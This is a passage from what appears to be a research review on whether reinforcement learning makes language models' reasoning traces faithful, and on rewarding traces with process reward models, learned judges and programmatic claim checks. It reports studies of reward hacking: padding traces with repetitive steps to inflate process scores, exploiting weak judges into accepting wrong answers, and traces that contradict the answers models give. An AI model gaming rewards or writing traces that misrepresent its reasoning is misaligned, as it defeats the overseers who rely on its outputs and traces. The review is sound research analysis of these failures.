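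OpenAI's o4-mini had a step necessity of 88% both in classifying reviews as positive or negative and in solving GSM8K problems. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model scored 40% on reviews and 91% on GSM8K. GPT-5.4 scored 0.1% on reviews and 9% on GSM8K, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 11% and 4%. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reasoning-focused reinforcement learning is the strongest predictor of faithfulness in their sample.

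The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the study does not test any model before and after reinforcement learning. Its R1 models are distilled versions, which learned by imitating R1's solutions. The argument is also partly circular. xAI has not disclosed how it trained Grok-4, and the study classes Grok-4's reasoning mode as not trained with reinforcement learning partly because the model's answers did not depend on its steps.

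The o4-mini result also looks suspicious. When the researchers gave the model a review and one sentence of its reasoning, it recovered its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while random guessing would do so about half the time. One possible cause is blank or unreadable replies, which could also inflate step necessity if the test counted them as changed answers.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, got a different result for a smaller distilled R1 model. For questions a model had answered correctly, they corrupted one step of its trace, removed everything after that step and made the model continue. They measured how often the final answer became wrong, which tests how strongly the trace constrains the answer. They distinguish this from whether the trace reflects the model's internal computation.

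| Model | GSM8K | MMLU (general knowledge) | BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The R1 model followed corrupted steps less often than the others on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. This may mean that it is better at correcting mistakes. Correcting a mistake in the trace counts as lower dependence on it, so higher or lower dependence does not by itself show whether the reasoning is better.

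In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) make a better-controlled comparison by testing different versions of the same models. They inserted a flawed argument for a wrong answer at the start of the trace. They counted a model as faithful only if its reasoning or answer changed in response, and all parts of its output supported the same position or explained why the position changed. Its output without the inserted argument also had to be consistent.

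| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3% | 65.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) only | 60.1% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% | 50.9% |

Adding reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the score by 13.7 percentage points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. Applying it directly to MiMo's base model made almost no difference. Most failures across the models Han and colleagues tested were inconsistencies after the flawed argument. For example, some models continued the flawed reasoning and then gave a different answer without explaining why. An unexplained correction like this can produce the right answer and still count as unfaithful. The decline is therefore a concern for anyone auditing traces, but it does not show that the models reason worse.

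### More useful traces, less dependence on them

*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) shows that the same model's traces can improve by one measure and get worse by another. The study concerns image quality assessment, in which a model looks at a picture, writes an assessment and gives a score. The researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to match average human ratings, without rewarding the content of the trace. They measured performance by the rank correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings, where 1 means identical rankings.

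To find out whether scores depended on traces, they kept the picture and replaced the trace with one the same model had written about another picture. A model that relied on its trace should then score the wrong picture. These results are from a test set of artificially distorted images called KADID-10k:

| Model | Correlation with its own traces | Correlation after the swap | Correlation with the other picture's ratings |
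|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 7B, after training | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.36 |
| 32B, before training | 0.58 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| 32B, after training | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Before training, both models followed the swapped trace and almost ignored the picture. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model relied mostly on the picture, while the 32-billion-parameter model still relied heavily on the trace.

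Training also made the traces more useful. When the untrained 7B model received traces from the trained one, its correlation rose from 0.60 to 0.88. The trained 7B model depended little on these better traces, since it still reached 0.88 with the untrained model's traces. Good traces mattered more at 32B, where the trained model's correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.66 when it was given traces from before training.

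In a further test, replacing traces with meaningless filler of the same length barely changed any model's performance, even before training. The untrained models could evidently score pictures without a meaningful trace, but would follow a misleading one. Swapping traces therefore shows whether a model can be misled, not whether it needs the trace to do well.

Li and colleagues also found that an answer reward can strengthen a shortcut unrelated to image quality. In one experiment, they repeated a neutral sentence eight times in the prompts for most of the highly rated training pictures and included it only once in the prompts for most of the low-rated ones. The trained model's correlation was 0.89 when the test prompts followed the same pattern, but only 0.59 when the researchers reversed the pattern.

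### Explanations for the conflicting results

The best-tested explanation for the conflicting findings is that the studies measure different properties. Li and colleagues found that the same models produced more useful traces and depended on them less, so those two findings are compatible. A trace can also mention a hint, as in the tests by Xiong and colleagues, without causing the answer.

Studies that examine the content of traces also disagree, so differences in measurement do not fully explain the conflicting results. *FaithRL* (2026) compares each step with a reference solution, which is closer to measuring validity. It reports no meaningful improvement when GRPO trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions that require combining several facts. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that GRPO increased unfaithful content in correctly answered responses from small reasoning models.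 Wen and colleagues, by contrast, saw a rise in valid traces in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics. The studies differ in model size, task and judge, and it is unclear which of these explains the disagreement.

Whether the model needs to write out steps also matters. In their direct-answer runs, Yu and colleagues found tasks on which written reasoning gave no advantage. Jia and Mu found that models depend more on their traces when tasks are harder for them. For example, when they corrupted numbers in the traces, Gemma followed the error in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Their comparison used finished models, so applying it to changes during training is an inference. Greater dependence on traces also doesn't guarantee openness, since Xiong and colleagues found that hints were harder to detect on more difficult questions.

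The quality of a model's traces before training may affect whether answer-only training improves or degrades its reasoning, but this has been only partly tested. In the 40-task study, tasks with higher initial scores tended to have higher final scores, with rank correlations of 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. Yu and colleagues also found that on eight low-scoring tasks, fine-tuning on enough expert traces before reinforcement learning raised both scores and final accuracy. Written steps could therefore help on some tasks where the model had not learned to use them. But good starting traces don't always prevent declines, because the largest declines in the study by Han and colleagues came when reinforcement learning followed SFT. The two studies used different metrics, and nobody has applied both sets to the same runs.

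Some evidence also suggests that training length matters. Xiong and colleagues saw most gains in the first 300 steps, while Wen and colleagues saw validity improve slowly throughout their run. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a study of supervised training, found that a gap between correct answers and correct traces appeared partway through training and closed late. Reinforcement learning may not follow the same course, since an answer reward gives the model no correct traces to imitate. The claim that longer training would reverse the declines in CIR and SR is still conjecture.

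The limit on response length is a separate factor. When Xiong and colleagues raised it from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens during mathematics training, their 1.5-billion-parameter model became slightly more accurate, but its average monitor score fell from 0.36 to 0.29.

The difference between text and images is the least tested explanation. A model may be able to answer directly from a picture without relying on its trace, which would fit the results for image quality. But Yu and colleagues found declines on text alone, and the 7B and 32B image models behaved quite differently on the same pictures. To isolate the effect of images, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same scenes, one with pictures and the other with complete written descriptions, and compare how much each copy's answers depend on its traces.

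## Whether a learned judge can supervise reasoning reliably

One training run can produce hundreds of thousands of traces, far more than people can read, so developers who want to reward reasoning need a model to score it. These models make mistakes. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring traces more common, including those that score well by mistake, so a scoring model that is accurate at the start of a run can be unreliable by the end. DeepSeek cited this kind of reward hacking when it decided against process reward models (PRMs) for R1.

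### Step labels from people

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM on human labels for the steps of about 75,000 solutions. The PRM predicts the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of these probabilities. One step rated as probably wrong therefore gives the whole solution a low score, much as one false step invalidates a proof. Ten steps at 0.95 each give a score of 0.60, while nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.10 give about 0.09, although their average is 0.90.

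Human labels are expensive, so the researchers looked for the most informative solutions to label. They favoured those with a wrong answer and a high score from the current PRM, because the PRM must have misjudged at least one step. In a smaller experiment, a similar selection method made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. Favouring wrong answers also meant that labellers saw relatively few solutions that reached the correct answer through flawed reasoning, which an answer check misses.

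The researchers tested the PRM only by choosing among finished solutions, not in reinforcement learning. On recent mathematics and science exams, 72.9% of the solutions it chose were correct, compared with 61.3% for a majority vote. But selection is an easier test than training, because the model that writes the solutions cannot learn to exploit the PRM's mistakes.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

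Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the human labellers with an automatic procedure. They cut a solution off after a given step and have another model, the completer, finish it $N$ times. If $m$ of the $N$ completions reach the right answer, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y_{\text{soft}} = \frac{m}{N}, \qquad y_{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m \geq 1, \\ 0 & \text{if } m = 0. \end{cases}$$

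If three of eight completions succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The researchers trained their PRM on hard labels, which were simpler to use.

They checked the method against their own labels for 160 steps from GSM8K. With four completions per step, the hard labels were right 86% of the time, but accuracy fell as the number of completions grew. If the completer recovers from a wrong step one time in five, at least one completion succeeds 59% of the time with four completions and 83% with eight, so more completions give more wrong steps a good label.

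Wang, Li and colleagues used their PRM for reinforcement learning. Rewarding Mistral-7B after every step raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on the harder MATH dataset. A learned reward model that scored only the whole solution raised accuracy to 81.8% on GSM8K and 31.3% on MATH. They did not include a run rewarded by an exact answer check, so their results do not show whether the PRM would add anything to an answer-only reward.

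An early result also suggested that the PRM became less effective at judging solutions as the model it trained improved. Before reinforcement learning, choosing the best of 256 solutions with the PRM beat a majority vote on MATH problems, 37.3% to 35.1%. Afterwards, the majority vote did better, 42.3% to 41.1%. The researchers suspected that the original PRM was too weak to supervise the improved model.

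*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) raises the more basic objection that labels from sampled continuations measure how likely a solution is to succeed from the current step, not whether that step is correct. Crossing out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, for example, but it would get a good label because nearly every continuation would answer 1/4.

### Four rewards for one vision-language model

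Jia and colleagues compared a PRM with two uses of a judge during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct four times on ViRL, a set of questions about images, using GRPO with eight responses per question. One run used only the answer reward. Each of the others added a different score for the trace:

- a visual PRM rated each step true or false, and the researchers averaged the ratings
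- a judge gave each trace its own score between 0 and 1
- the same judge ranked all the correct responses to a question against one another

The researchers tested the trained models on 500 questions from each of five benchmarks. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, to judge whether each trace agreed with its final answer. The last column of the table counts only responses that were both correct and consistent.

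| Reward | Accuracy | Correct but inconsistent | Correct and consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.0% | 1.7% | 47.3% |
| Answer only | 53.6% | 6.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer and PRM | 49.1% | 2.3% | 46.8% |
| Answer and individual judge scores | 53.8% | 1.5% | 52.3% |
| Answer and ranking | 55.9% | 1.2% | 54.7% |

The answer reward improved accuracy, but nearly all of the improvement came from responses whose traces contradicted their answers. The PRM prevented most of the contradictions, but also most of the accuracy improvement. Ranking did best on both measures. Its 7.3-point lead over the answer reward in the last column reflects both higher accuracy and fewer contradictions.

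Jia and colleagues attribute the PRM's poor result to the trained model's responses drifting away from those the PRM had learned from. Their reward formula may also have contributed because, as written, it adds the PRM's score to wrong answers as well as right ones. A wrong response with every step rated true would earn 1, the same as a correct response with every step rated false. The same problem affects individual judge scores, but the ranking gives every wrong answer zero.

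The answer-only run's share of correct and consistent responses peaked at about 51.2% between steps 20 and 30, then fell to 47.4% by step 140. Over the last 80 steps, its inconsistent responses, whether right or wrong, rose from 6% to 19% of the total. The PRM run's share of correct and consistent responses also levelled off and then declined, though its inconsistency stayed fairly low. Only the ranking run kept improving in both accuracy and consistency. If the researchers had stopped the answer-only run at its peak, the ranking run's lead over it would have been about 3.5 points.

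The size of the decline also varied between runs. In a separate comparison, another answer-only run on ViRL reached 52.9% accuracy, with 49.9% of responses both correct and consistent. That second figure is 2.5 points higher than in the first run, a slightly larger gap than the 2.4 points by which ranking beat individual judge scores. The evidence that judges helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that ranking is the best way to use them. Training on GSM8K, which has no images, reduced inconsistency from 5.0% to 3.4% without a judge.

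### How ranking changes the advantages

To turn a ranking into rewards, Jia and colleagues treat it as a set of pairwise contests. A correct response gets one point for each correct response ranked below it and half a point for each tie. If $K$ responses are correct, and response $i$ has $b_i$ below it and $c_i$ tied with it, its score and ranking reward are

$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \frac{1}{2}c_i}{K-1}, \qquad r_i^{\text{rank}} = s_i - \operatorname{mean}(s_1, \dots, s_K).$$

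Suppose the judge ranks response A first, B and C tied for second, and D last. Their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. Subtracting the mean gives ranking rewards of +0.5, 0, 0 and −0.5. Each response also earns 1 for its correct answer. The table shows the resulting advantages both when the group also contains four wrong answers and when it contains only these four responses.

| Response | Ranking reward | Total reward | Advantage, four wrong answers in group | Advantage, no wrong answers in group |
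|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.5 | 1.5 | +1.79 | +1.41 |
| B | 0 | 1 | +0.89 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | +0.89 | 0 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Each wrong answer | none | 0 | −0.89 | not applicable |

With an answer-only reward, each of the four correct responses would have an advantage of +1 in the mixed group and 0 in the group without wrong answers. The ranking stops the update from reinforcing D in the mixed group and provides a training signal when every answer is right. Even with the ranking, a wrong answer can never score higher than a right one, because a correct response always totals at least 0.5.

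However, a mistaken ranking can do harm. If D is actually the soundest derivation and all the answers are correct, the update makes the model less likely to produce D.

Allowing the judge to declare ties is useful because GRPO magnifies small differences in score. Suppose a judge gives four correct responses individual scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79, and the differences are only noise. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are about +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If the judge instead declares a four-way tie, the advantages are all zero.

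Jia and colleagues also tested how much the rewards changed when the judge assessed the same responses four times. The average variance was 0.026 for individual scores and 0.016 for rankings. This suggests that rankings are more stable, but stability alone is weak evidence of accuracy, since a judge that always declared a tie would have a variance of zero. Other ways of converting ranks into rewards gave similar results, with between 53.2% and 54.7% of responses both correct and consistent.

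### What the judges could not check

The questions in this experiment were about images, but the judge received only text. When scoring traces individually, it was instructed not to count a plausible reference to the image as an error unless the text contradicted it. A trace that describes two repelling poles as attracting, as in the earlier magnet example, could therefore get a high score. The PRM received the image but produced the worst result on the combined measure. However, that measure depends on consistency, which a judge can usually assess from text alone, so the comparison may understate the value of access to the image.

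The ranking prompt also included the reference answer, while the prompt for individual scores did not. If the reference answer is 10 and a trace concludes that X = −11, the mismatch is a strong clue that something is wrong. Some of the ranking's advantage may therefore come from including the reference answer.

Jia and colleagues inspected the judge's consistency checks by hand and found two recurring errors. When the answer options appeared only in the image, the judge could not match a letter to the object in the trace, so it sometimes reported a contradiction that did not exist. It also sometimes mistook a provisional answer for the trace's conclusion and missed a later correction.

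Even a perfect consistency check would not measure whether the reasoning is valid, so a trace that reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes would count towards the 54.7%. The judge was instructed to look for invalid assumptions and calculation errors, and training may well have reduced them, but the experiment does not show by how much.

### Filtering responses with a PRM

Ye and colleagues keep the PRM's scores out of the reward altogether. In their method, PROF, the PRM only helps decide which responses the model trains on. The usual version works as follows:

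1. The model writes eight responses to a question, and a program checks the answers.
2. A PRM scores every step, and the method averages the scores for each response. A large penalty removes correct responses from contention if they have only one step or at least 30.
3. The method ranks right and wrong responses separately. It favours right responses with high averages and wrong responses with low ones.
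4. It keeps four responses, as close to two right and two wrong as possible, and applies GRPO with the ordinary answer reward.

Suppose five responses are correct, with average scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3, and three are wrong, with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. PROF keeps the correct responses with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and the wrong ones with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, while the other four responses have no effect on the update. A correct response with a poor trace is therefore neither reinforced nor penalized. If all eight responses are correct, the four that PROF keeps have equal rewards and the model learns nothing, whereas the ranking reward would still distinguish between them.

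Ranking right and wrong responses separately matters because a wrong response often contains many correct steps. When the researchers ranked all eight responses together, the filter removed too many wrong ones and performed worst of the variants they tested.

They trained three models and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. They also tested a version that filters correct responses with the PRM but discards incorrect ones at random.

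| Training method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 23.4% | 11.6% |
| GRPO with the answer reward | 37.2% | 49.9% | 23.6% |
| PRM score added to the reward | 35.3% | 47.3% | 15.7% |
| PRM filters right and wrong responses | 39.6% | 51.7% | 22.7% |
| PRM filters right responses only | 40.2% | 50.6% | 25.4% |

Adding the PRM's score to the reward lowered accuracy for all three models. Filtering right and wrong responses helped both Qwen models but left Llama slightly worse than GRPO did. The PRM came from the Qwen family and was trained on Qwen-style solutions, so it may have scored Llama's wrong responses inaccurately. Discarding Llama's wrong responses at random avoided the problem.

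Gains on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 1.8 points but varied widely across benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 6.5 points on AMC23 but fell by 3.1 on AIME24. Without AMC23, the average gain would be about 0.6 points. PROF also sampled twice as many responses per question as the GRPO run in the table. In a separate comparison with equal compute, Ye and colleagues still found a gain of almost two points.

Claude found flawed reasoning in 26% of the correct responses that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave before training. Discarding the half of the correct responses with the lowest process reward model (PRM) scores removed 66% of the flawed ones, which would leave flaws in about 18% of the rest. Discarding half at random would have removed about 50% of the flawed ones, so the PRM was better than chance but far from reliable.

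After training, Claude found flaws in 8% of correct test responses from the GRPO model and 6% of those from the PROF model. The first audit used a different sample of responses, so the fall from 26% to 8% may not be entirely due to training. If most of it is, the answer reward improved validity much more than the filter did. The study gives no margin of error for the two-point difference between the models.

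Ye and colleagues also scored each step by how often the model reached the right answer when it continued from there. The PROF model's steps scored higher on all five benchmarks, by 9% to 37%. *Math-Shepherd* used the same measure for its labels. A higher score means that the steps led to right answers more often, but the steps themselves may still be incorrect.

### How repetition raises a process score

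When Ye and colleagues added the PRM's score to the reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to write long, repetitive traces. Its responses became far less varied, and its accuracy fell below that of the model trained with answer-only rewards.

Averaging step scores makes this kind of hacking easy. If three of four steps are true and one is false, the average is 0.75. Adding 12 trivial but true steps raises it to 15/16, or about 0.94, without fixing the error. PROF removes very long traces and gives no direct reward for a high score, which reduces the incentive to pad but does not eliminate it. When the researchers kept four responses from increasingly large groups, accuracy first rose and then fell, probably because stricter selection gave the PRM's errors more influence.

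Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw more severe reward hacking when a PRM provided the entire reward. They trained the PRM on the *Math-Shepherd* data and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The PRM's scores rose quickly while the model's accuracy fell, and its responses became almost entirely repetitive.

Their solution is to tie the step rewards to the probability of a correct final answer. A reward model estimates $h_t$, the probability that step $t$ is the first to put the right answer out of reach. The reward for the step is

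$$r_t = \log(1-h_t), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \log \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t).$$

The product is the estimated probability that the whole trace leads to the right answer. Each step's reward is zero or negative, so adding filler can't raise the total. This may be one reason the model did not start repeating itself.

Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.9% with the ordinary process reward model, 43.7% with an answer-only reward, and 48.5% with the new step reward, which needed no answer key during this stage of training. Combining the new reward with the answer check gave 49.7%. A process reward can therefore improve accuracy if it is hard to exploit.

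But the same design limits how well the reward model can judge whether a step is valid. When Zhang and colleagues train it on a solution with a correct answer, they treat every step as sound. A solution that cancels the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 would teach the reward model that this step is sound. Tying a process reward closely to the final answer makes it harder to hack but less able to identify the flaws that the answer reward misses.

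### Training against a judge without an answer key

The problem is worse if the judge has to decide whether the answer is right. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) used GRPO to train small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K problems. The judge received the problem and the solution but not the reference answer, and the reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct.

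The table shows results for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, which had an accuracy of 33% before this training. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge initially accepted 80% of correct answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 | Accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
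| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |

The judges accepted more and more wrong answers, while the model's accuracy stayed flat or fell. Within each model family, the larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but size did not reliably predict this across families. The three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ended up accepting between 47% and 89% of wrong answers.

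Many of the accepted solutions were fluent and mostly correct. In one problem, a 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that three people drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added these up to 31 instead of 41. The Qwen2.5-7B judge gave the solution a reward of 0.82 out of 1.

When Wang replaced the judge with the reference answers, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points. The smaller model still showed no clear gain, so the judge was not the only reason it failed to improve. But its accuracy collapsed only with the weakest judges, not with the reference answers.

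An answer check protects systems such as the ranking reward from this failure, since the judge cannot make a wrong answer count as correct. The trace has no similar check, so if the judge accepts a fluent mistake in a response with a correct answer, nothing else in the reward will catch it.

A judge that reasons before giving its verdict is harder to exploit, but it can still be exploited. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models against judges with 1.7 billion parameters on tasks that have no answer key. All the models eventually got very high scores from the judge used in training. According to a much larger judge, however, the models trained against a non-reasoning judge had become very poor. Those trained against a reasoning judge reached a higher peak and then declined less as training continued.

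### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A judge can also reach a correct verdict through bad reasoning. This is most likely when it compares two responses, since a guess is right half the time. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with human ones. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. They counted a critique as flawed if it differed too much from the human one, so these figures may include some critiques that gave sound reasons the human critic left out.

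The same study found very few correct answers with invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems whose answers could take many values. Claude's audit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a much less favourable result, but it also counted skipped steps as flaws. The contrast between the two tasks supports the idea that having few possible answers encourages lucky guesses. It also means that a judge trained only on whether its verdicts are right has the same weakness as a model trained on multiple-choice questions.

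Judge models also had difficulty checking the critiques. On 49 examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly assessed whether a critique was sound 73% of the time, and GPT-5 mini 49% of the time. When the models instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, their accuracy rose to 92% and 86%. The sample is small, but the improvement suggests that judges do much better with a good reference. The marking schemes in Mang and colleagues' rubric experiment serve a similar purpose.

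In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge gives the same reasons for a verdict as people do. They split each human explanation into separate points and matched each point with at most one of the judge's reasons. The judge's rationale consistency is the average share of human points it matches. This measures agreement with people and does not establish that the judge's stated reasons caused its verdict.

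In one example, two responses offer advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. People preferred the second response and gave four reasons, including that the first left out the product's name and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also chose the second. o3 gave three of the four human reasons. o3-mini gave none of them and instead cited the response's emojis and its label saying it was under 100 characters, without checking the length.

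The best of 19 models had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. Some models that reached the right verdict about equally often differed greatly in their reasons, so a developer who chose a judge by accuracy alone could easily pick one that relies on superficial features.

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that training a judge only on its verdicts made its reasons worse. They used GRPO to train Qwen3 models as judges. When they rewarded only the right verdict, rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21, and the share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they multiplied the verdict reward by a score for matching human reasons, rationale consistency rose to 0.37 and one-sided praise almost disappeared.

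Judges trained with the combined reward were also more accurate. On two benchmarks of difficult comparisons, the 30-billion-parameter judge averaged 84.6% with the combined reward and 80.3% with the verdict reward. A model trained with the combined-reward judge scored 69.1% on a creative writing benchmark, compared with 62.0% for a model trained with the verdict-reward judge. However, the combined reward raised rationale consistency in creative writing only from the untrained judge's 0.24 to 0.25, so much of the improvement did not carry over to a new subject.

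The researchers also tried rewarding the judge only for its reasons, not its verdict. The judge then learned to give reasons that matched the human reasons but a verdict that contradicted them.

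## Rewards based on checkable claims and on the trace's effect on the answer

Judges and PRMs make mistakes that a model in training can learn to exploit. In some subjects, developers can do without them because an ordinary program can check statements in the trace, such as that a chess move captures a pawn or that 13 plus 28 is 41. Another approach rewards the trace for its effect, such as changing the model's answer, regardless of whether its statements are true.

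### Checking claims about a chess position

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, developed a method called verifiable process supervision (VPS). They tested it mainly on chess puzzles, in which a model must choose the best move in a given position.

They first fine-tuned the model on 10,000 synthetic traces built from analyses by Stockfish, a strong open-source chess engine. Every trace discusses three candidate moves in a fixed format. This stage mainly teaches the model where to put each claim, so that a simple program can later find it by matching text patterns.

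During reinforcement learning, the program extracts the claims from each trace and gives each kind of claim a score between 0 and 1. The rules of chess determine whether a move captures a piece or gives check. Stockfish supplies the reference values for forced checkmates, the size of a player's advantage, the chance of winning and the likely continuation. A final test of consistency is whether the model chose the move that its own trace gave the highest chance of winning.

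One of the synthetic traces considers taking a pawn on f4 with Black's rook. It puts Black about 3.20 pawns ahead, with a win rate of 87.03%, and concludes that this is the best move. A win-rate claim gets full credit if it is within 0.1 percentage points of Stockfish's figure, and the credit falls in a straight line to zero at 10 points. If Stockfish's figure were 85%, the claim would be 2.03 points off and score about 0.81. (The two numbers in the published example don't fit together. By the paper's conversion formula, a lead of 3.20 pawns means a win rate of about 76%, so if the lead is right, the win-rate claim would score zero.)

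The total reward for a response is

$$R = R_{\text{form}} + R_{\text{acc}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k r_k, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1.$$

Here $R_{\text{form}}$ rewards the right format, $r_k$ is the score for claims of type $k$, and $w_k$ is that type's weight. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 1. $R_{\text{acc}}$ is a small chess network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, so the answer reward in this experiment is also a matter of degree. A good trace can make up for a weaker move. A move with a 90% chance of winning and a reasoning score of 0.3 gets a reward of 1.2, excluding the format reward, while one with a 70% chance and a reasoning score of 0.6 gets 1.3.

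The weights change during training. For each type of claim, the method keeps a running average $\mu_k$ of the model's recent scores and gives more weight to the types with the most room to improve:

$$w_k \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{1-\mu_k}{T}\right).$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much the weights differ, and a minimum weight keeps any type from disappearing. With $T = 1$ and three types whose averages are 0.95, 0.30 and 0.05, the weights are about 0.19, 0.36 and 0.46. In one run, the model learned to identify checks within 50 steps, and the weight for that type dropped to the minimum of 0.05. By the end, predicting the continuation had a weight of 0.24, although the model's training score for it never reached 0.05.

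### Equal accuracy, different traces

Kim and colleagues compared VPS with training on the answer reward alone, starting from the same fine-tuned models. The win-rate error in the table is the average gap, in percentage points, between the model's claim and Stockfish's figure.

| Model and training | Best move chosen | Consistency | Win-rate error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.2% | 0.961 | 31.0 |
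| Qwen3-8B, answer reward | 53.4% | 0.721 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, VPS | 53.6% | 0.978 | 21.8 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fine-tuning only | 21.5% | 0.978 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, answer reward | 54.1% | 0.312 | 73.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, VPS | 54.5% | 0.985 | 28.6 |

VPS hardly changed how often the models found the best move, but it prevented the damage to their traces. The scores may overstate that damage, because a missing win rate counts as an error of 100 points. The smaller Qwen3-4B, trained on the answer reward, chose the best move 54.6% of the time, but its average error was 100 points and its consistency was zero, as they would be if it had stopped writing win rates. Kim and colleagues also observed that models trained on the answer reward often left win rates out or gave nearly the same one to every move. The reader loses the analysis in either case, though leaving out a win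 rate is less misleading than giving a false one.

Claims about captures are easier to assess because anyone can check them on the board. Qwen3-8B got 21.5% of them right after training on the answer reward and 61.5% after VPS. More than a third were still wrong after VPS, even though it rewarded the model for getting them right.

A model is expected to improve on the claims it is rewarded for, so a test outside the reward is more informative. The researchers reordered the win rates in finished traces and then let the model answer. The chosen move changed in 93.6% of positions for the VPS model and 41.5% for the answer-trained one. The consistency reward probably explains much of this difference, because it rewards the model for choosing the move with the highest stated win rate. Still, the result is evidence that rewarding a trace changes more than its text, because the VPS model's answers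 depended more on that text.

Kim and colleagues also tried replacing the program with a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which scored traces for qualities such as relevance and clarity. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4o rated the resulting traces 2.2 overall, compared with 3.4 for those from VPS. The judge seemed to reward thinking aloud that looked careful, whether or not the claims were true. Using the judge added about 25% to the training time, while VPS added about 3% because the researchers had run Stockfish on all the positions in advance.

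The fixed format made little difference to how well the models handled other prompts. When a prompt asked for free-form reasoning, the VPS model's accuracy fell by 4.8 points and the answer-trained model's by 4.1. By these figures the VPS model lost slightly more, although the paper describes it as more robust.

### Arithmetic in word problems

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment on GSM8K with Qwen3-0.6B. The program checked whether each calculation in the trace was right and whether the final answer matched the trace's conclusion.

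| Training | Accuracy | Correct arithmetic steps | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 44.6% | 63.8% | 82.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then answer reward | 76.0% | 65.8% | 62.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then VPS | 76.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

The answer reward slightly improved this model's arithmetic but clearly harmed its consistency. It made both worse in the base version of the same model.

The researchers also tried each check separately. Rewarding only correct arithmetic brought correct steps to 90.6% and consistency to 81.7%. Rewarding only consistency brought correct steps to 86.3% and consistency to 86.5%, so it improved the arithmetic substantially without checking it. This is likely because a response can get both the answer reward and the consistency reward only if its trace reaches the right answer, which bad arithmetic usually prevents.

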